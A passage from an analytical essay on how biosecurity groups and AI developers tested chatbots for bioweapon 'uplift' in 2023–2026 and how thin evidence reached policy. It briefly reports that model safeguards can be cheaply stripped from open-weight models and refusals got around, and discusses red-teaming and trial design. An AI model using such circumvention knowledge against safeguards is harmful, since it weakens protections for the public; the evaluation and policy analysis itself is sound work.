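But the same argument can justify almost any rule, because a large enough loss outweighs nearly any cost. A sceptic could accept the $10 trillion figure but doubt that the rule would halve the risk. If it reduced the risk by a thousandth, the break-even point would be 1 in 100 a year, and the case would be much weaker. Whether tests catch dangerous models is therefore at least as important as how dangerous the models are, and the participants at the meeting could not answer either question.

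As evidence about chatbots, the Center's summary is weaker than NTI's report. NTI indicated roughly how many experts held each view and described their disagreements. The Center's summary includes none of the participants' views, so readers cannot tell whether the people from OpenAI and Meta supported or opposed the liability proposal. Confidentiality probably encouraged company staff and officials to be frank, but it also meant that only attendees could learn from what they said.

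The meeting was more useful for making contacts and choosing priorities. The Center planned to go back to the participants in 2024 for help with the forum, the testing rules and the liability law. By February, it had begun working with leading AI companies on proposals for tests. Jassi Pannu, a participant from Stanford University, led much of the Center's later writing on the subject, and Greg McKelvey of RAND co-wrote an article with the Center's staff. The Center might have made these contacts anyway.

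### Smaller groups

Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, had held a meeting earlier in the year. It works on biosecurity among other subjects, so it is not a biosecurity nonprofit in the same sense as NTI or SecureBio. According to *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, Helena began a six-month review in January 2023 and consulted nearly 100 experts. It then brought senior people from government, industry, think tanks and universities to the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre at Bellagio for two and a half days. Many of them worked for governments and spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

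Mark Dybul, a doctor and a member of Helena, wrote the resulting statement with input from the participants, and Helena published it in July. Its proposals included government task forces on AI, compulsory DNA screening, limits on who can use powerful models, stronger oversight of risky pathogen research, and better early warning of outbreaks. The task forces would set up technical groups to develop ways of testing AI models. Helena wanted them funded and run in ways that would protect them from undue influence, a precaution found in few other proposals from 2023.

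Helena does not describe any trial of its own. Its main example of what a chatbot can do is an unnamed academic exercise that closely matches the MIT classroom session. In Helena's account, the chatbot gave students step-by-step instructions for producing a virus, but Soice and colleagues had reported that the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a method. Helena also wrote that such instructions would not let an untrained person produce a pandemic agent today, and that the students might have found the same things without AI if they had more time and training. The abstract of the MIT paper includes neither caveat.

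In *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*, a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Nelson and Rose (2023) divide the making of a weapon into steps, from the first malicious intention to the release of an agent, and consider how AI tools might affect each one. They also sort specialised biological tools by what they can do, how well developed they are, and which uses carry the most risk. They wanted to make claims about AI and weapons more specific because they thought people could easily overstate the danger or fail to notice it.

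This is a good way to find where a safeguard might help and to decide what to test. It cannot replace the tests, because somebody still has to estimate how much a tool helps at each step, and the errors multiply. If each estimate in a six-step process could be wrong by a factor of two, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 64. Nelson and Rose presented their report as a starting point for assessing risks and safeguards, and their announcement does not mention any trial of a model.

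Other groups soon read the report. Rose attended the Johns Hopkins meeting, and SecureBio cited the report and Sandbrink's article in comments to NIST for the argument that AI could lead to both more attackers and worse attacks. SecureBio had run its own tests but relied on other people's papers for this general framework.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has since paid more attention to specialised tools. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues wrote about narrow AI models trained on biological data, which they thought could help at several steps in making a weapon. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes work by the Centre and RAND on a "risk register" for monitoring these tools. Such a register could draw on test results, but compiling one is a separate task from running the tests.

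The Engineering Biology Research Consortium published a white paper, *Security Considerations at the Intersection of Engineering Biology and Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2023. It covers three possible sources of danger: the design of new biological parts, laboratories that run experiments automatically, and language models. An intern, a postdoctoral scholar and the associate director for security programmes at the consortium compiled and edited it. They described each area, identified security concerns and suggested ways to reduce them. The consortium's summary does not mention testing a chatbot.

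The white paper ends with a call for an international forum. NTI had made a similar recommendation in October, the Johns Hopkins Center proposed its American forum in December, and Helena had called for task forces in July. So four organisations recommended some kind of new standing body within about six months. That may be good advice, but it is also easy for experts to agree on, because people who disagree about the danger can all support meeting again to discuss it. The four were also not fully independent. For example, staff from both the consortium and the Johns Hopkins Center had taken part in NTI's project.

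The Federation of American Scientists (2026) later took a similar approach, using a workshop as the basis for a report on AI and biology, with money from the Future of Life Institute. The federation's Global Risk Program led the project and lists forecasting, research and policy analysis among its methods.

### Johns Hopkins turns to evaluation

The Center gave its first detailed advice on testing on 2 February 2024, when Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) answered NIST's request for public comment on how to carry out its duties under the executive order. *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments* repeated the November advice to begin with pandemic risks. It also said that tests should determine whether an AI system gives people more access to dangerous information or abilities than "alternative public sources" do, a comparison that is close to the definition of uplift and that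 the November summary had left out.

The reply also drew on new evidence. RAND had published its scores eight days earlier, and OpenAI its trial two days earlier. Citing both, the Center wrote that current language models might not help anyone plan a biological attack, although their rapid improvement was a reason for concern. In November, it had been more worried about what models might soon offer an attacker. The Center deserves some credit for reporting results that made the danger look smaller, because groups that warn about a danger do not always do so.

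The Center did not want every model with a dangerous ability shut down, because vaccine developers, for instance, might have good reasons to use one. It asked NIST to explain when developers should change a model, restrict access to it or keep it from the public. It also wanted open-weight models treated separately and cited the hackathon paper as evidence that people can cheaply remove these models' safeguards.

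In June, the Center released a preprint on what to test first. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, began by looking up what 12 AI developers had published about their biological tests as of 15 March:

| What the developer had published | Developers |
|---|---|
| A detailed account of its approach | Anthropic, OpenAI |
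| A statement that it had done some testing, with few details | Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| Nothing | Cohere, EleutherAI, Mistral, Stability AI, Together AI, xAI |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published thresholds for the results that would make them take further action. Microsoft had set thresholds but kept them private. Google DeepMind had reported in a paper that its testers asked a model 50 hostile questions about biological risks, but a later version of the paper left out the section containing this. The Center's researchers knew about it because they had kept a copy of the earlier version.

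This survey was useful and needed no access to any model. It also shows how hard the published thresholds were to interpret. Anthropic would consult experts if people below expert level became more than 25% more accurate on a set of weapons-related questions than they were with Google alone. If they got 40% right with Google, a 25% increase could mean a score of 50%, relative to the starting score, or 65%, in percentage points. The wording that Pannu and colleagues quote fits either reading, and the second requires two and a half times as much improvement.

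Pannu and colleagues reviewed the trials by RAND and OpenAI and warned that the studies were too small and too few to settle the matter. They were right, although for RAND's finding they cited its October 2023 report, which came out before the comparison was ready. They also noted that the experts in OpenAI's trial were more accurate with GPT-4 on all five measures, though the differences were not statistically significant. Assuming that models would keep improving rapidly, they took this as a sign that future models might offer a real advantage.

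All five results favoured GPT-4. If GPT-4 made no difference and the results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But the same people did all five tasks, and a group that happened to include a few stronger biologists would tend to do better on every one. The true chance is therefore higher than 3%, perhaps much higher. The pattern is a reason to run a larger trial, but it cannot replace one.

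In the preprint, Pannu and colleagues mainly proposed testing for capabilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens. A list of pathogens makes rules easy to follow, but it goes out of date and may give people a false sense of security, because biologists can now combine parts from different organisms and nobody can predict exactly what an attacker will choose. They also thought that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" was too vague and did not work well for biodesign tools, which do not write plans.

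The researchers took seven categories from an American policy on risky biological research and listed the AI abilities that might correspond to each. One category, for example, covers work that makes a pathogen harder to treat. Scientists and officials had already spent years arguing over these categories for laboratory experiments, so AI testers would not have to start from scratch. The researchers acknowledged that a list made for laboratory research may miss dangers that appear only when people combine several AI tools.

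Pannu and colleagues did not design any tests. They wrote that governments and developers still had to turn the categories into standard tests, with different methods for different kinds of model. A language model could answer questions, but a model trained on genetic data would need computing tasks. They said each test should have a threshold, chosen in advance, and a set of actions to take if a model crossed it. They added that it would be very informative to find that most biological models could not do these things. This matters because a testing programme that could only produce alarming results would not persuade many sceptics.

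Two of the seven authors, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes of Carnegie Mellon University, had already co-written a paper on using language models for autonomous chemical research, so the Center was working with people who had practical experience of what these models could do. The paper also describes a model trained on genomes, whose academic developers had left out data on certain viruses as a precaution. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained the published model with such data.

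### Advising on tests by others

The Center's later articles were mostly about who should have to test. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), published that August, welcomed a voluntary promise by developers of biological models to test them before release, but called such promises "necessary but insufficient". The promise also did not specify which abilities to test for. Inglesby and his colleague Anita Cicero had themselves signed it as supporters.

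In November 2024, three members of the Center's staff and two researchers from RAND wrote an article for *Nature*. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described tests that Los Alamos National Laboratory was carrying out with OpenAI. Since July, people there had been asking GPT-4o for help with ordinary laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive and using a centrifuge. The article argued for much more work of this kind and urged governments to decide what would count as adequate testing. The Center had been asking for that since the meeting a year earlier.

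Pannu, who had joined the Center by then, testified to a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025. In her testimony, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), she could draw on far more published evidence than Inglesby had in 2023. Unlike Inglesby, she named her sources, which included eight sets of test questions or tasks, two of them from SecureBio. Some language models now outscored expert virologists on SecureBio's virology test, but on other tests models still did worse than experts or needed significant development.

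This evidence still had limits. Pannu explained uplift as more people being able to carry out an attack, and told the subcommittee that leading companies test how much uplift their models provide. But the question sets she cited do not measure uplift. The largest laboratory trial with novices, by Hong and colleagues, did not appear until the following year.

She made five recommendations. Congress should give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, the authority to define which biological AI models are dangerous enough to need oversight, and the money to update that definition at least every six months. CAISI should also track language models and automated laboratories with regular tests. The other three covered controls on sensitive biological data, safety rules for organisms designed with AI, and a law on synthetic DNA.

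Inglesby had described two of these problems two years earlier. Companies could report their test results to CAISI, but federal law did not require them to, and still no law required all DNA buyers to use a supplier that screens. Inglesby had also wanted to build partly on Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Pannu was encouraged by CAISI's work with companies on language models but was more worried about biological models, which many developers released without basic safety checks. She wanted CAISI to develop tests for biological models and link the results to required safeguards. She said the Center and other groups had made "initial progress" on deciding which abilities were dangerous. Under her proposal, the government would build and run the tests.

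The Center has therefore worked mainly as an adviser on testing. It has helped decide what tests should look for, and it told NIST that it was developing proposed benchmarks with AI companies, which is close to designing tests. But the Center's own list of its work on AI and biology includes ten replies to government consultations and similar proposals from February 2024 to October 2025, and a dozen papers up to June 2026. None of the titles describes a test of a model. Staff from Johns Hopkins University helped with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but the university is much larger than the Center.

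Several of the papers on that list from 2026 are about restricting access to a small amount of especially sensitive biological data, much as hospitals restrict access to patients' records, so that fewer people can train a dangerous model. Pannu told Congress that more than 100 researchers had endorsed some form of this. These restrictions could reduce the risk from biodesign tools even if reliable tests for them take years to develop, but they would do less to reduce the risk from chatbots, which learned much of their biology from public text.

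## Why most biosecurity groups did not run tests

Of the four biosecurity nonprofits prominent in 2023, only SecureBio published a test of a chatbot that year. NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience do not seem to have explained publicly why they did not publish one. Some of NTI's interviewees described obstacles to testing in general, but did not discuss NTI's own choices. The three groups' reasons therefore have to be inferred from what they published and from what a test would have required.

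### Access to the models

AI developers controlled who could use a model before its release. OpenAI chose the outside experts who saw GPT-4 early, and Anthropic gave its experts a private interface. A nonprofit without an invitation could not have tested those versions. In half of OpenAI's later trial, experienced biologists used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The nonprofit could not have copied that half either. OpenAI ran that version on isolated servers, supervised the biologists in person and took away their phones.

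However, the students in the same trial used the ordinary GPT-4, which was equivalent to a version OpenAI already offered to outside programmers. Any group with an account and enough volunteers could have run a similar trial. Both MIT exercises also used models that were open to the public or free to download. Lack of access explains why few outsiders tested unreleased models, but there must be other reasons why so few tested released ones.

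A released chatbot may refuse questions that it could answer, so testing it can understate the model's capabilities. But a group that wanted to know what the public could do with a chatbot in 2023 needed to test the public version.

### Cost and skill

OpenAI found its trial expensive because it had to pay participants, build software and keep the material secure. Every participant was an American citizen or permanent resident, passed a criminal background check, received training and signed a confidentiality agreement. Two outside experts checked the answers. OpenAI said that cost, time and the risk of spreading dangerous information limited the trial to 100 people.

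But some tests take far less time than others. The table shows roughly how much time participants spent on five of them, not counting the time of organisers and scorers.

| Exercise | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT class | 9–12 | 1 | 9–12 |
| MIT and SecureBio hackathon | 17 | 1–3 | 17–51 |
| OpenAI's trial | 100 | about 3 | about 310 |
| RAND's trial | 45 | up to 80 | up to 3,600 |
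| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | 153 | up to 156 | up to 23,900 |

A small policy group could hardly have run the laboratory trial on its own, but a written comparison would have been much easier. With two equal groups, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of one standard deviation, which is very large, requires 16 people per group. The hackathon had 17 participants, so adding a second group of the same size using only the internet would have been enough to detect an effect that large. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation requires 63 people per group. Paying those 126 people $50 an hour for two hours would cost $12,600. Having two experts each spend 20 minutes on every person's answer would take 84 hours and, at $150 an hour, cost another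 $12,600.

These rates are invented, and the total of about $25,000 leaves out staff, security and legal advice, but that amount is not prohibitive. The foundation that paid for the hackathon also gave SecureBio $37,000 to improve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

Skill was probably a bigger obstacle than money. Testers must know how to get the best out of a model and recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic thought experts needed more than 100 hours with a model to understand what it could do in their field. Even OpenAI's outside specialists had trouble getting useful results from the base version of GPT-4. The Johns Hopkins Center was also fairly new to the subject, since the earliest item on its own list of AI work is Inglesby's testimony of 8 November 2023.

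But groups could hire people who had these skills. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) wrote in *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities* that SecureBio had expanded its technical team over the previous year because AI was advancing so quickly. RAND got help from Gryphon. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center could presumably have done either, so they lacked testing skills partly because of whom they chose to hire.

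### Law and dangerous information

Carter and colleagues reported that some of the most informative tests would be illegal or irresponsible. For example, testing whether a chatbot could obtain a controlled chemical would break the law, and testing it with a harmless chemical would not fully answer the question. A tester can check whether a model will suggest a new harmful agent, but making the agent to find out whether the design works might be irresponsible.

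A good set of test questions can itself be an information hazard, because it shows what specialists fear most and could help an attacker get past a model's safeguards. Testers can use milder questions instead, but some of NTI's experts warned that safeguards might work well on those and still miss the real dangers.

Export control laws are another difficulty because they cover technical information that someone could use in a biological weapons programme. People who worked on DNA screening told NTI that they were very unsure whether the laws applied to their software and databases. Carter and colleagues expected the same doubts about future tools for reducing AI risks. The laws may be one reason OpenAI admitted only citizens and permanent residents to its trial, though it did not say so. That rule would have been awkward for a group with many foreign partners, like NTI.

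These obstacles mostly affect the more ambitious tests. A group can compare a public chatbot's answers with internet search results without buying a controlled chemical or making a pathogen. OpenAI reduced the hazard by basing each of its five tasks on a different agent, so that no participant learned a whole process. OpenAI and RAND both published scores but not the full answers. In their advice to NIST, Pannu and colleagues cited members of a federal biosecurity board who had similarly recommended publishing the basic result of dangerous research "without methods or details".

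A more serious worry is the number of people who learn something dangerous by taking part. OpenAI pointed out that each repetition of its trial would expose a new group, and other developers' trials would add to the total. If five nonprofits had each copied OpenAI's trial, 500 more people would have spent hours researching biological threats. This is a good reason for groups to share one well-designed trial, but it doesn't justify all of them avoiding testing.

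A few of NTI's experts, including some who knew language models well, were frustrated that colleagues would not describe the risks in specific terms. They said this had hindered safeguards and left people less sure how serious the danger was. The experts also disagreed about who should handle the sensitive work. Some favoured closed government agencies, others favoured a small group of trusted companies and institutions, and one wanted a formal body independent of governments. A cautious nonprofit might reasonably have put off testing until this was settled, but neither NTI nor the Center gave that as its reason.

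### Who was supposed to test

In its summary of the November 2023 meeting, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that AI developers were best placed to understand what their models could do, while biosecurity experts inside and outside government were best placed to understand the nature and likelihood of pandemic threats. On this view, it makes sense for a biosecurity group to tell developers which dangers to look for and leave the testing to them.

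Finding out whether a chatbot helps beginners more than a search engine does requires a controlled comparison of people using each. AI developers and virologists can't answer the question from their knowledge of models or viruses alone, and they don't necessarily have experience running such comparisons.

The obvious objection to the Center's view is that developers would judge themselves, since they would choose the questions, decide how thoroughly to test the model and control what the public learned. The Center recognised this problem and proposed independent evaluators and government spot checks, which would have reduced it. It also thought that developers should learn more about biology and the government more about AI.

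According to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, Anita Cicero, the Center's deputy director, later said people needed to listen to developers about what the next generation of models might be able to do. But she and her co-authors had also written in *Science* that developers' promises to evaluate their own models were "important but cannot stand alone".

In July 2023, Anthropic called for impartial third parties to do independent testing, and nonprofits that knew biology were natural candidates. SecureBio later began doing this testing, but NTI has mostly commented on other people's evaluations. For example, when OpenAI classified its own ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in biology, NTI published an article that called this a "significant step".

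Groups that test models for developers have their own conflicts of interest. Some developers pay SecureBio for evaluations, and in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, gave SecureBio $17.2 million for early detection of outbreaks. A separate division of SecureBio does the outbreak work, and the grant gives neither OpenAI nor its foundation formal control over what SecureBio says about models. Even so, a group that only comments on models can more easily do without money from the companies it criticises.

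### Tests that nobody published

The other groups may have tried chatbots without publishing any tests. Staff could have tested models privately or under contract to a developer, and a confidentiality agreement could have prevented them from mentioning it.

The best-documented contract work came from a company, Gryphon. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a Senate forum that December that his staff had been working with AI developers since February. Anthropic had approached them first. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge needed for a biological weapon and asked each one at least ten times, because a model's answers can vary. Casagrande shared only a general summary of the results. The models answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical questions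 nearly always.

"At least sometimes" is a low bar when testers ask so often. A model that is right 20% of the time has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A beginner who asked once would probably get a wrong answer, and one who asked ten times might not know which answer to believe. Questions that the models nearly always answered correctly are more worrying.

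Gryphon also worked with developers to test versions that imitated older models, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse, which Casagrande took as a sign that the next generation would make fewer mistakes. No nonprofit could have run this test without a developer's cooperation.

Anthropic has not named the biosecurity experts who spent more than 150 hours with its model. The dates fit Gryphon's account, so some of the experts probably worked for Gryphon, but others may have come from nonprofits.

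There is less evidence about the nonprofits themselves. SecureBio published its own exercises, and its growing technical team may well have done other work in private. Dillon Leet, a staff member at the Johns Hopkins Center, attended the November meeting, and OpenAI's report on its trial lists an author with the same name. The report does not give affiliations, so this could be someone else, or the same person in a different job. There seems to be no public evidence that staff at NTI or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience tested models privately in 2023.

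Unpublished results can also mislead. Casagrande told senators at the forum that in RAND's trial, which Gryphon had helped to run, teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams without one. He called the finding preliminary and said the teams did not differ significantly on the scientific side. Seven weeks later, RAND's final scores showed no significant overall advantage for the teams with chatbots.

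### Whether the groups should have tested

Most of the groups were arguably right to stick to commentary. They knew how governments oversee laboratories and DNA companies, and AI developers needed advice on this. RAND was already comparing chatbots with the internet, and OpenAI's trial followed soon after. If a policy group's staff had spent an afternoon with a chatbot and found nothing alarming, the result might have falsely reassured officials, because Anthropic's experts had needed far longer. Some proposals, such as DNA screening, also made sense whatever the tests showed.

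These groups can be criticized for relying on weak evidence without checking it. NTI cited the MIT classroom exercise, and Helena used a very similar one as its main example. Neither reported repeating the exercise with a group that had only a search engine, although a dozen volunteers could have produced a rough comparison in an afternoon. The blogger 1a3orn did try some searches. In December, Casagrande still thought nobody had run a comparison large enough to show how much chatbots could help an attacker.

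SecureBio's emphasis had changed by February 2024, when Esvelt and colleagues wrote that current models did not seem to increase biological risk significantly, citing RAND and OpenAI. SecureBio's own exercises could not have shown this, but the classroom exercise might have suggested it eight months earlier if it had included a control group.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argued at the same event as Cicero that researchers should understand what biological AI models can do before governments regulate them. The Center did not want to wait. Even if rules should come first, the groups asking for them could have done more to find out how large the risk was. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Pannu and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that there had been only "a handful of efforts" to address the biological risks of AI models, including the Los Alamos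 tests.

SecureBio later showed that a small nonprofit could contribute a good deal to AI companies' biological risk evaluations. Epoch AI found that benchmarks, such as SecureBio's virology test, made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio needed several years and specialist staff to make this contribution, so the other groups could not have done the same in the summer of 2023.

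Cost, access and the law are good reasons not to run a large trial, but much weaker reasons not to run a small comparison. The groups most likely ran no small comparisons because they saw themselves as advisers. It would be unreasonable to expect every adviser to run tests, but any group that relied on the classroom exercise could have warned readers that it did not compare the students with people using only the internet. NTI came fairly close to this by reporting that its experts disagreed about how much a chatbot helped beyond what a search engine could do.

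## How test results reached recommendations and governments

Less than six months after the one-hour MIT classroom exercise was published, members of the US Congress could read about it in an official briefing, and NTI had cited it to support a recommendation. Readers can follow the footnotes from one document to the next and see which of the exercise's limits the later documents left out.

### From the classroom to the footnotes

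Carter and colleagues cited the exercise twice in NTI's report, both times because chatbots had pointed users to laboratories that do work for customers. In the chapter on risks, they described hiring these laboratories as a way around a lack of laboratory skill (note 46). In the chapter on solutions, they cited the exercise as a reason for the laboratories to check their customers (note 73), and such checks became part of NTI's fifth recommendation.

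The finding about outsourcing came from only one of the three groups in the class. Soice and colleagues wrote in their results that this group had asked how a scientist without the right skills might get the work done, but in their abstract they credited the answer to the chatbots in general. In NTI's report, Carter and colleagues turned this into the statement that language models "have been shown to flag opportunities for outsourcing". They also left out that the exercise lasted an hour and had no comparison group, and that Soice and colleagues themselves said it was not rigorous.

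Still, one answer is enough to show that a chatbot can make a suggestion, so the exercise could support what NTI used it for. Soice and colleagues at MIT thought that outsourcing could give someone with "negligible scientific training" access to a dangerous virus. Carter and colleagues were more careful, writing that it was unclear how much cooperation an attacker could get from a laboratory.

None of the report's 79 endnotes cites another test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. The closest is a Carnegie Mellon University paper on a language model that planned chemistry experiments. The researchers had also checked whether their system would help with illegal drugs and chemical weapons. According to Kuiken, it refused some of the requests, but they thought a user could get around the refusals. Carter and colleagues cited the paper twice as an example of automated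 science but did not mention this check.

In its summary of the November 2023 meeting, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that growing evidence of what models could do for scientists had added to its concerns. Note 3 lists five sources for this: NTI's report, the report by Nelson and Rose for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a paper on governing biodesign tools, and two studies of language models in science, one of them from Microsoft Research. The note does not cite the MIT exercise, so a reader looking for evidence about novices would have to go to NTI's report and from there to the MIT paper.

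The Center said in note 4 that the effect on barriers to biological weapons was unclear. It added that the government should keep studying the threat so that its rules would not needlessly slow useful work.

| Document | Main evidence cited on the danger | What became of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | Their own class | In the methods section, but not in the abstract |
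| Carter and colleagues, October | The MIT class and interviews | No details of the class, but a clear account of the experts' disagreement |
| Kuiken, 22 November | The MIT class and two other experiments | No details of the class, but a counter-argument |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, December | NTI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and three papers on AI in science | A general statement that the effect is unclear |

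The specific limits were left out after the first step, though a general caution remained throughout. An official who reads that the effect is "unclear" knows to be careful, but not what evidence is missing. If the official had read that nobody in the class did the task with only a search engine, the obvious next step would have been to ask for that comparison.

### The briefing for Congress

Kuiken wrote his briefing for the Congressional Research Service, which gives members of Congress nonpartisan analysis. He introduced the exercise as "a recent study" and repeated almost word for word the abstract's list of what the chatbots had supplied. He did not mention the methods section, but he followed the list with the objection that having information is not the same as being able to use it.

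He called the severity of the danger "an open debate" and cited NTI and Helena. But NTI had relied partly on the MIT class, and Helena's main example was an exercise that closely matches it, so members of Congress who followed the footnote for a second opinion would have found much the same evidence again.

Kuiken also listed bills that members of Congress had introduced in July 2023. One, with versions in both chambers, would have made the health department assess whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens or weapons. Another would have required a public health strategy for threats from AI. NTI's report came out three months after the bills, so it cannot have prompted either. The MIT paper came out a month before them and might have prompted them, as might OpenAI's account of its GPT-4 tests, published in March.

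### Whose evidence the groups passed on

NTI's report cites no AI developer's tests for biological danger, even though developers had started testing before the nonprofits and had more to report. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of their tests. The only experiment on chatbots and pandemics that the report cites came from MIT and SecureBio. The other two experiments that Kuiken described as warnings came from Carnegie Mellon and from a drug-discovery company that had used its own model to generate toxic molecules.

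NTI depended on developers for information about safeguards. Carter and colleagues cited OpenAI's rewards for people who report faults, and Anthropic's launch of Claude 2 as an example of a staged release. They gave no source for their statement that many developers had taken part in red-teaming. That information may have come from the interviews, since four of the named participants worked for developers.

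The claim fits the Johns Hopkins Center somewhat better. Inglesby's testimony cited Anthropic's account of its red-teaming, and in February 2024 the Center relied partly on OpenAI's trial. But OpenAI's trial made the danger look smaller, so citing it did little to spread alarm. In 2023 the groups passed on one another's work, most of it commentary, more than they passed on the developers' work.

### The executive order

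President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) covered powerful models that could, among other dangers, make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use biological weapons. A model with this ability was covered even if its developer had added safeguards.

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to begin work on benchmarks for harmful abilities, including biological ones. The Department of Energy had the same deadline for planning its own testing tools, and had to consult AI companies, universities, civil society and outside evaluators as appropriate. Within 90 days, the Department of Commerce had to start requiring companies to report their red-teaming results. Until the guidelines were ready, these reports had to include the results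 of any tests companies had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. Each company could therefore choose its own test for about six months, and even a weak test would satisfy the order.

The reporting rules initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A developer that used 10²⁴ operations would have to report a model trained mainly on genomes, but not an ordinary chatbot.

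The order also called for more study of how large the danger was. The Department of Homeland Security had to report to the president on which types of AI model posed the greatest risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk*, an explanation of the order by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biological risk from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

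The sections on testing in Biden's order cite no study and name no nonprofit. The nonprofits did have some contact with government. NTI's participants included someone from the White House science office, and government officials had attended Helena's meeting earlier in the year. But NTI launched its report on the day Biden signed the order, so the timing does not show that the published report influenced it. Inglesby's testimony and the Johns Hopkins meeting both came after the signing, so the ten White House staff at that meeting could take ideas from it only into later rules.

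### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government had chosen biological misuse as a theme for its AI Safety Summit in advance. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described the two areas of focus as misuse, with biological and cyber attacks as the leading examples, and loss of control over advanced systems. NTI's launch, two days before the summit, almost certainly came too late to affect that choice.

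In the week before the summit, the UK government published a longer analysis, the *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. It reports that "studies have shown" AI systems may tell users how to obtain biological and chemical materials. The sentence does not describe the studies, so a reader who skips its footnote cannot tell whether it refers to a one-hour class or a large trial. Gizmodo quoted the sentence in an article on the paper.

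Further on, however, the officials wrote that it was unclear whether the most capable models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because "studies do not yet control for this". Neither NTI's report nor the Johns Hopkins summary described this gap in the studies as clearly. RAND had begun comparing models with existing tools by then but had not published the scores. The officials also thought that current systems had only a limited effect on biological and chemical security.

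On 1 November, ministers and other summit participants discussed misuse at a roundtable chaired by Canada's industry minister. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), GPT-4 and similar systems "make it slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks", including by designing biological weapons. The summary thus presented as definite, though small, an effect that had been an open question about a week earlier. Some participants may have known of unpublished results, or the summary may have shortened a more careful discussion. The government published the summary as host of the summit, not as a statement of its own policy.

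The groups may have had some influence on the discussion paper. Its section on biology begins with AI's potential to "accelerate advances in the life sciences", from training scientists to speeding up their work, and then reports that experts disagree about the danger. NTI's report uses the same phrase, gives a similar range of examples, and describes the same disagreement. The resemblance suggests some contact between the people involved, but doesn't show who borrowed from whom. The UK Government also had its own sources. It said in a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, that the paper drew on intelligence assessments.

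### What would probably have happened anyway

The groups' influence is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. But neither the MIT paper nor NTI's report can have started the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began recruiting its outside testers ten months before the MIT paper and fourteen months before NTI's report, and Anthropic had published its own account by July 2023.

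The reporting rule in Biden's order would probably have included biology anyway, because leading developers had already promised the White House in July to test for biological risks. The order turned part of that promise into a requirement to share results.

The groups may have done more to increase the demand for outside evaluators. In June 2023, Soice and colleagues asked for specialists in catastrophic biological risk to test every new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. But Anthropic also called for more independent testing in July, so officials who consulted only developers could have heard the same advice. SecureBio's later work for several developers is better evidence of influence, because those developers used what a biosecurity nonprofit had made.

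The groups are more likely to have influenced the lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Sandbrink, NTI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience were all writing about biodesign tools in 2023, and nobody would have got the idea from red-teaming a chatbot. Government scientists could have thought of it themselves, though.

The nonprofits probably had the most influence on DNA screening. The US government had recommended since 2010 that DNA companies screen their orders, and NTI had been working on the problem for years. Chatbots gave the groups a new argument for screening, and Biden's executive order on AI gave them a chance to get part of their proposal adopted. Officials might have tightened the guidance without any concern about AI, but they seem less likely to have included DNA screening in an order on AI if biosecurity specialists had not been pressing for it.

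### Thin evidence and precaution

Critics complained that people repeated thin evidence until it looked solid. The blogger 1a3orn had made a version of this complaint about one policy paper. Repetition can mislead even when every document quotes its source correctly, because readers may count the same result several times.

In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 20% chance that chatbots give novices real help, which is odds of 1 to 4. The official also thinks that the classroom result is three times as likely if chatbots help as if they don't:

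counted once: 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or a 43% chance

counted three times: 1/4 × 3³ = 27/4, or an 87% chance

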